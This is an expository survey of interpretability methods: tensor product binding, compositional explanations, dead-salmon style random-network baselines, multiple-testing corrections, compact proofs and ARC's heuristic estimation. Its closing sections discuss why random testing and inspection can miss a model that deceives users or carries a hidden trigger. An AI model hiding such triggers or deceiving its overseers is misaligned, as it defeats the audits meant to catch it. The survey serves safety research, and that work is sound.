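Dictionaries, steering vectors and most probes treat an activation as a sum of concept vectors, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. If "dog" is (1, 2), "bites" is (0, 1) and "man" is (3, 1), then "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" both add up to (4, 4), so the total doesn't show who does the biting. The network has to bind each word to its role in the sentence, which cognitive scientists call the binding problem.

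Tensor product representations solve it by multiplying before adding. Each word, or filler, has a vector $f$, each role has a vector $r$, and the outer product $f r^\top$ represents the pair. The whole sentence is the sum

$$T = \sum_i f_i\, r_i^\top.$$

Let the role vectors be (1, 0, 0) for the subject, (0, 1, 0) for the verb and (1, 0, 1) for the object. The two sentences then become different matrices:

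$$T_{\text{dog bites man}} = \begin{pmatrix}4&0&3\\3&1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad T_{\text{man bites dog}} = \begin{pmatrix}4&0&1\\3&1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

We recover a filler by multiplying the matrix by a vector $u$ whose dot product is 1 with the role we want and 0 with the others. For the subject, $u$ is (1, 0, −1). Multiplying the first matrix by $u$ gives (4 − 3, 3 − 1) = (1, 2), which is "dog", and multiplying the second by $u$ gives (3, 1), which is "man". Such vectors exist whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

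One could instead give "dog as subject" and "dog as object" unrelated vectors and still add the vectors. That would also distinguish the sentences, but it would require a new vector for every combination of word and role, and it wouldn't show that both combinations involve a dog.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that networks actually have this structure, and that several familiar findings follow from it. They used sentences such as "the linguist will see the student", with 77 occupations and five verbs. For each of six models, they trained filler vectors, role vectors and a final linear map to reproduce the model's activations. $R^2$ was above 0.90 for three models that produce sentence embeddings and above 0.60 for three ordinary language models, whose activations they took at the full stop.

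From this one fit, they derived four methods that the report has so far treated separately:

- Vector analogies work because the pairs that two sentences share cancel out, which leaves the difference between two fillers in the same role.
- A linear probe for the subject does the same job as multiplying by $u$. Probes that Zhang and McCoy calculated from their fit were about as accurate as ones they trained.
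- An entry in a sparse autoencoder corresponds to one word in one role. Autoencoders built this way reconstructed the activations with an average $R^2$ of 0.96.
- Activation patching replaces the filler in a role. When Zhang and McCoy calculated the replacement activations instead of recording them, the effects on three language models were almost identical to those of ordinary patching.

Patching the calculated part of the activation changes the model's answer, so the evidence goes beyond a good fit. But most of these results would also hold if every combination of word and role had its own unrelated vector. The patching experiment used filler vectors of 128 numbers and role vectors of four, for only 82 words and three roles. With that many dimensions, the final linear map can send each combination to any vector, so a close fit doesn't show that the vectors for "linguist" as a subject and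 as an object have anything in common.

A better test is to leave some combinations out of training. A model that has learned "student" as an object and other words, such as "linguist", as subjects should then predict the activation for "student" as a subject. Zhang and McCoy report that their fit generalised to held-out combinations, but they describe the experiment as exploratory. This experiment deserves more attention than the matching scores because it tests the part of the proposal that a plain sum lacks.

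The sentences also had one fixed pattern, and the researchers supplied the roles. Real sentences contain clauses inside clauses, and nobody knows in advance which roles a model uses. A transformer may need binding less than the dog example suggests, since it keeps a separate vector for every token and still has access to those at the original positions of "dog" and "man". Binding matters most where one activation has to summarise several words, such as the one at the full stop.

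Tensor products are consistent with the linear representation hypothesis. When $T$ is written out as one long vector, it is still a sum, and "dog as subject" still has a direction. But tensor products add a rule that relates this direction to the one for "dog as object", and a list of dictionary entries doesn't contain that rule.

### Explanations that fit together

The same problem arises for explanations. A researcher may label thousands of neurons or dictionary entries correctly without knowing how the labels together explain the whole network. Most methods score the parts one at a time, so this gap doesn't affect the scores.

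*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question with category theory, the mathematics of how structures and the maps between them combine. It separates a model's syntax, a diagram of its parts and connections, from its semantics, the function each part computes. We can describe a part from its place in the diagram or from the function it computes. The paper requires both routes to give the same description, a condition called commutativity.

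Suppose one part of a network doubles a number and the next adds three. If these descriptions are right, we should be able to combine them and find that the whole network doubles the number and then adds three. Someone who sees a few examples might plausibly label the first part "detects large numbers", but combining that label with "adds three" won't correctly describe what the network does.

Many explanations can pass this test, including useless ones such as "computes a function". Gauderis and colleagues therefore add two requirements. The description of each part must be detailed enough to reconstruct its function to within a chosen error, and the shortest explanation that satisfies this is best. To find short explanations, they propose rewriting the model into simpler parts without changing what it computes. For instance, a 4 × 4 matrix that mixes information about animals and colours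 has 16 numbers. If a change of coordinates turns it into two separate 2 × 2 blocks, only eight numbers remain, and the description of each block needs to cover only one topic.

This defines a complete explanation more exactly than most of the field does, but it is harder to apply. The length of a description for a human depends on the reader, so Gauderis and colleagues measure the rewritten model's size instead, which leaves the same kind of gap that Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge. Small errors in the parts can also grow when the parts combine. If ten parts in a row each double their input, an error in the first part's output is 512 times as large by the end.

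### Hard or neglected?

Questions about weights have been neglected mostly because they are hard, and researchers have sensibly worked on easier ones. Bushnaq and colleagues needed an elaborate training procedure for a model about 1/120 the size of Llama-3.1-8B, and the result was still fragile. Questions about reasoning over many tokens are also hard, because the existing theory assumes a state of fixed size.

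The reply is only partly right about training. Barez and colleagues rate research on how models develop as low in scalability and unlikely to have an impact soon, and they note that checkpoints are hard to obtain. Most developers don't publish them. But Pythia's checkpoints have been public since 2023, and Ji and colleagues describe their 2026 study as the first to compare the theory's geometry with an independently identified circuit in a pretrained language model, so lack of access can't explain all of the delay. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* observes that this line of research grew out of the mechanistic interpretability community but uses different tools. The unfamiliar mathematics may have put people off.

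Binding is the clearest case of neglect. In 1990, the connectionist Paul Smolensky published the tensor product method for combining concepts into a sentence. The method uses only multiplication and addition, and Zhang and McCoy were able to fit it to current models using simple sentences from a single template. The field adopted Smolensky's idea of distributed concepts but made little use of his method for combining them.

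## Neglected questions about error: false discoveries and claims of absence

Researchers have also neglected the questions of how often an apparent finding is due to chance and how anyone could establish that a network lacks a mechanism. The borrowed mathematics is little help with the first. Fourier analysis finds waves in any list of numbers, and persistent homology produces bars for any cloud of points, so researchers need a separate rule for deciding when a result could be chance. That rule has to come from statistics, which interpretability researchers have used only occasionally. Gardner's group, for example, shuffled spike times to find out how long a bar would be by chance.

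Neuroscientists learned this from a 2009 study in which Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis tested each small cube of the brain image separately, and some cubes appeared to respond to the task. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, the response disappeared. *Go Figure* (2025) objects that people often cite the study as proof that brain scans are unreliable, although its only message was that researchers should make this correction. The original data are lost, so the paper repeats the scan with another dead salmon, and its results match the original ones both before and after correction.

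### Ten thousand chances to be wrong

Suppose a researcher looks for a "lying neuron" in a network with random weights. The researcher runs ten true and ten false sentences through it, records 10,000 neurons, and correlates each neuron's activation with the true-or-false label. For simplicity, assume the activations are independent draws from a bell curve, so no neuron carries any information about truth.

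With 20 sentences, a neuron has a 5% chance of a correlation beyond ±0.44, the usual threshold for significance, so about 500 of the 10,000 neurons will pass. The strongest correlation will typically be about ±0.77, which would look convincing in a plot.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. A neuron counts as a hit only if its p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong when there is nothing to find) is at most 0.000005, which requires a correlation of 0.83. This keeps the chance of even one false hit among all 10,000 neurons to at most 5%, but the test would also miss a neuron that really does track lying with a correlation of 0.6. More data is the best remedy, since with 200 sentences the required correlation falls to 0.32.

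The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the expected share of hits that are false instead of trying to exclude every false hit. It ranks the p-values and accepts the $k$ smallest if the $k$-th is at most $0.05 \times k/10{,}000$. If 50 neurons have p-values below 0.00025, it accepts all 50, because chance would produce only about 2.5. The researcher could also pick the best neuron and test it on new sentences, where the ordinary 5% threshold applies because there is only one test.

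All these corrections except the last require counting every test that was run. A researcher who repeats the tests across 12 layers and four wordings of the prompt has run 48 times as many. Methods that learn a direction by gradient descent, such as distributed alignment search, choose among infinitely many candidates, so there is no number of tests to divide by. The researcher can instead repeat the whole search on a network that contains nothing to find.

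### The same analysis on an untrained network

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and looked for correlations between its activations and whether the review was positive. Without correction for multiple tests, many correlations were significant, and a simple probe also did better than guessing. Correction should remove the correlations, but the probe result is harder to dismiss because its accuracy is real.

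Méloux and colleagues therefore compare the trained network with $B$ random ones. They apply the same method to each, and compute

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B+1}.$$

If two of 100 random networks match the trained one, the p-value is 3/101, or about 0.03. Even 20 random networks are enough to reach the 5% threshold. The researchers tried this on three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks:

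- **Sentiment in BERT, 1,000 sentences.** Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing. None did significantly better than probes on random models, though the later layers came closer.
- **Parts of speech in BERT, 500 sentences.** Only the middle layers were significantly better than random models, and by a much smaller margin than over guessing.
- **Locations of places in Pythia-160m.** Here the random models kept their trained token vectors. A linear probe could already predict latitude and longitude from those vectors, with an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the end of the network, while the trained layers slightly improved it. The difference was highly significant by the last layers.

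The third result supports the earlier claim that language models represent geography, but most of the geographic information was already in the token vectors before the first layer.

Some saliency methods have the same problem as probes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of image classifiers, either all at once or layer by layer, and compared the saliency maps before and after. If a network computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the map of its sensitivity to each input is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the map. But some popular methods produced maps that still looked plausible with random weights. Causal methods can fail in the same way. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps, which matched an algorithm to random language models perfectly, also reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on a small random network for a task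 about whether pairs of vectors are equal.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders for trained and random versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. A language model described 100 entries from each autoencoder's dictionary, then used each description to judge whether the right tokens were marked in a text. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were very similar. They differed more in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

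Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network trained and randomised parts of the dictionary instead. In one version, the entries' directions stayed exactly as they were at the random start. In another they could move, but only while their cosine with the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. The scores barely suffered:

| Measure | Ordinary dictionary | Dictionary with random parts |
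|---|---|---|
| Variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of entries | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

"Random" is slightly misleading here, because an entry with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 to another direction learned in training, whereas two random directions in this model would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training could also still change when such entries fire. The table is stronger evidence against the scores than against dictionaries.

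The researchers' artificial data shows the same problem without this complication. They built activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were active much more often than others. All four kinds of autoencoder reconstructed 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. A rare feature contributes little to the average reconstruction error, so training puts little pressure on an autoencoder to find it, even though a safety researcher might care about it most.

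### When a hit on a random network is correct

Discussing their own results, Heap and colleagues argue that finding structure in a random network isn't necessarily a mistake, because such networks have real structure. In a random transformer, every token still has its own fixed vector, which the residual stream carries forward. One dictionary entry from an untrained Pythia model responded to the word "papers", and its description identified that word. When the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to nearly chance.

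Random layers don't destroy this structure either. If an activation is a sum of a few directions, $h = \sum_i z_i d_i$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

$$W h = \sum_i z_i\,(W d_i),$$

which is a sum of equally few new directions. An autoencoder could therefore find the same sparse features after the multiplication as before it. In experiments on small random networks with a ReLU, Heap and colleagues found signs that such networks may even make their inputs sparser.

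So the label "papers" is correct, but it would be wrong to conclude that training produced the feature. Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained models from random ones by counting how many different tokens activate each entry. In trained models this number grew with depth, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models the entries kept responding to only one or a few tokens. The interpretability score did not reflect this difference because single-word features are easy to describe.

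The test itself can also be unfair. When a picture contains a single object, a map that outlines it can look right whatever the network has learned. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) redesigned the image task so that each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label. Two methods in the paper, including one that had failed the original check, highlighted the right object in trained networks and gave visibly different maps for random ones.

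A comparison is therefore only as informative as the alternative it excludes:

| Comparison | What a better score for the trained network supports |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The activations carry some information about the property |
| All weights random | Training added some of that information |
| Trained token vectors, random layers | The layers added some of it |
| Activations in randomly rotated axes | Individual neurons matter, not just directions |

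### Explanations as estimates

Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as an estimated parameter, as a pollster treats the share of voters who support a candidate. The network is a system one can question, for example by asking what it would output if some neuron had the value 3. An explanation $e$ is a simpler model that answers the same questions. Its error is

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\; e\text{'s answer to } q)\big],$$

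where $\mu$ determines which questions matter and $D$ measures how far apart two answers are. A researcher also has to state which explanations are allowed, such as linear probes or circuits. Probe accuracy, circuit faithfulness and interchange intervention accuracy are all special cases.

Researchers would then report the best explanation's error, how much the result varies across datasets and random starts, and which rival hypotheses the explanation outperforms. If several explanations fit equally well, as in the tiny XOR networks of Méloux and colleagues' earlier study, they would report all of them. Most of this takes little compute. Several of the comparisons require no retraining and at most one extra run of the model per input.

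Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that researchers using the framework can still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, though readers would at least see the choice. They also exempt exploratory research, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. That is reasonable, but so much interpretability research is exploratory that the exemption could cover most of the field unless papers say clearly whether they are exploratory.

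### Why absence is harder to show

The opposite mistake would be to conclude that BERT has no representation of sentiment because it failed to beat 100 random networks. Méloux and colleagues averaged the activations over each sentence, and summarizing them differently or using more examples might have revealed one.

A single conversation in which a model deceives its user proves that it can, but proving that it never does requires ruling out deception in every possible conversation. If a developer tests a million random conversations and finds no deception, the rate is below three in a million with 95% confidence. At a billion conversations a day, that still allows up to 3,000 deceptions daily. Random tests are also very unlikely to find a hidden trigger. With Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, a trigger eight tokens long could be any of around $7 \times 10^{40}$ sequences.

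Looking inside the network doesn't automatically help. A probe can fail because the researcher chose the wrong concept, as with black and white discs in OthelloGPT. A description of a neuron may hold only on the kind of text it was based on. Disabling a component may change nothing because another one does the same job. Suppose two neurons copy the input, and the output is on if either neuron is. Removing either neuron alone has no effect, so someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

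To show that a model lacks a mechanism, researchers must define the mechanism and give an argument that covers every input. In the worst case, checking every input is computationally infeasible. Some researchers therefore try instead to prove that a model gives the wrong output on at most a certain share of inputs, whatever the cause.

### Proofs that use an explanation

The simplest such proof is to run the model on every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a model makes a shorter proof possible. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. The $64^4$ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, are few enough to check them all.

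The models solve the task by attending to large numbers and copying them. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. This explanation shortens the proof in stages:

1. Split the model into the head's QK and OV matrices and the direct path around the head.
2. Use the fact that attention computes a weighted average. For the input 9, 3, 20, 5, it is enough to check sequences that contain only 20, 5 and 9, or only 20, 5 and 3. If the model is right on all of those, it is right on the mixture. Three numbers give far fewer combinations than four.
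3. Replace the QK matrix with the simple rule "attend to larger numbers", and assume that everything the rule leaves out takes the most harmful value possible.

| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Check only pairs | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Check only pairs, without an averaging step | 34.9% | 2 million |

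The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It is a real claim about absence because it proves that the average model fails on no more than 4.7% of all inputs.

The averaging step in the third proof deals with the loss of tightness that occurs whenever a proof bounds parts separately. Suppose the score is $f(y) + g(y,z)$, where $f$ is 0 for $y=1$ and 10 for $y=2$, while $g$ is within 1 of 10 for $y=1$ and within 1 of 0 for $y=2$. The score is always at least 9. But adding the lowest value of $f$ (0) to the lowest value of $g$ (−1) gives a lower bound of only −1, because the two minima occur at different values of $y$. Moving the average of $g$ for each $y$ into $f$ first makes the first part always 10 and the rest at least −1, which gives the correct bound of 9.

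For proofs of the same length, guarantees were also tighter when the simple attention rule explained the model more accurately. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs as a general test of explanations, since the test favors accuracy and simplicity and doesn't depend on anyone's impression.

The main obstacle is small errors with no known pattern. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified each matrix behind the attention scores, the worst possible combination of errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. More layers would presumably make this worse. The researchers also learned nothing fundamentally new about the model from the proofs.

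By 2026, nobody had applied compact proofs to anything close to a language model. Wu and colleagues used the method on their networks for multiplying permutations, but those are also small and have a fixed, known task. A proof also needs an exact definition of failure, such as "the output is not the largest number", and nobody has an exact definition of a model deceiving its user.

### Estimates instead of proofs

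If 100 independent errors each add or subtract 1, a proof has to allow for a total of 100, although the total is typically around 10. Heuristic estimation gives up the proof's guarantee to get the more realistic number. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), by Christiano, Neyman and Xu, proposes treating quantities as independent until someone gives a reason not to.

Suppose a harmful output requires two neurons to fire together, and each fires on one input in 1,000. These facts alone prove only that the output occurs on at most one input in 1,000. A heuristic estimate that treats the neurons as independent would be one in a million. If we then learn that both neurons respond to the same word, the estimate should rise.

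A heuristic estimator is a procedure that takes a quantity and a list of such arguments and returns a best guess. The guess should be consistent with any proof among the arguments, so if one proves the quantity can't be negative, the guess shouldn't be negative. The 2022 paper lists six desirable properties and reports no known estimator that has them all. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, add that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, since it could then correct them. They also found barriers to building an accurate estimator for two specific problems.

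The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on this approach, has since adopted a more concrete goal. Running a network on random inputs already gives an estimate of its average output. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes that an algorithm with a suitable explanation of the network should be able to estimate this average at least as well. The explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person, because only the algorithm has to use it. This is a major departure from most interpretability research.

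One such algorithm works with distributions instead of individual inputs. If a neuron's input is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output after a ReLU is $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$. We can calculate this without running the network, whereas random sampling would need about 340,000 runs to get a typical error of 0.001. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes how to pass an approximate distribution through every layer this way.

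In May 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* reported a method that beats sampling on wide MLPs with random weights. It is still unknown whether any such method can match sampling on very deep or narrow random networks. Trained networks are a bigger problem, because training creates dependencies that a presumption of independence would miss. According to the paper, finding these dependencies will probably require access to the training process as well as the final weights.

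According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC eventually aims to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is acceptably small. Such events may be far too rare to appear in any sample. There is some evidence that a model's internals can help. The talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods using them beat ordinary sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs.

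Even a very small estimate would be weaker than a claim of absence, because it is an average over some distribution of inputs, and an attacker who knows a trigger doesn't choose inputs at random. The estimate could also be wrong in the cases that matter if the model contains a dependency that nobody has described.
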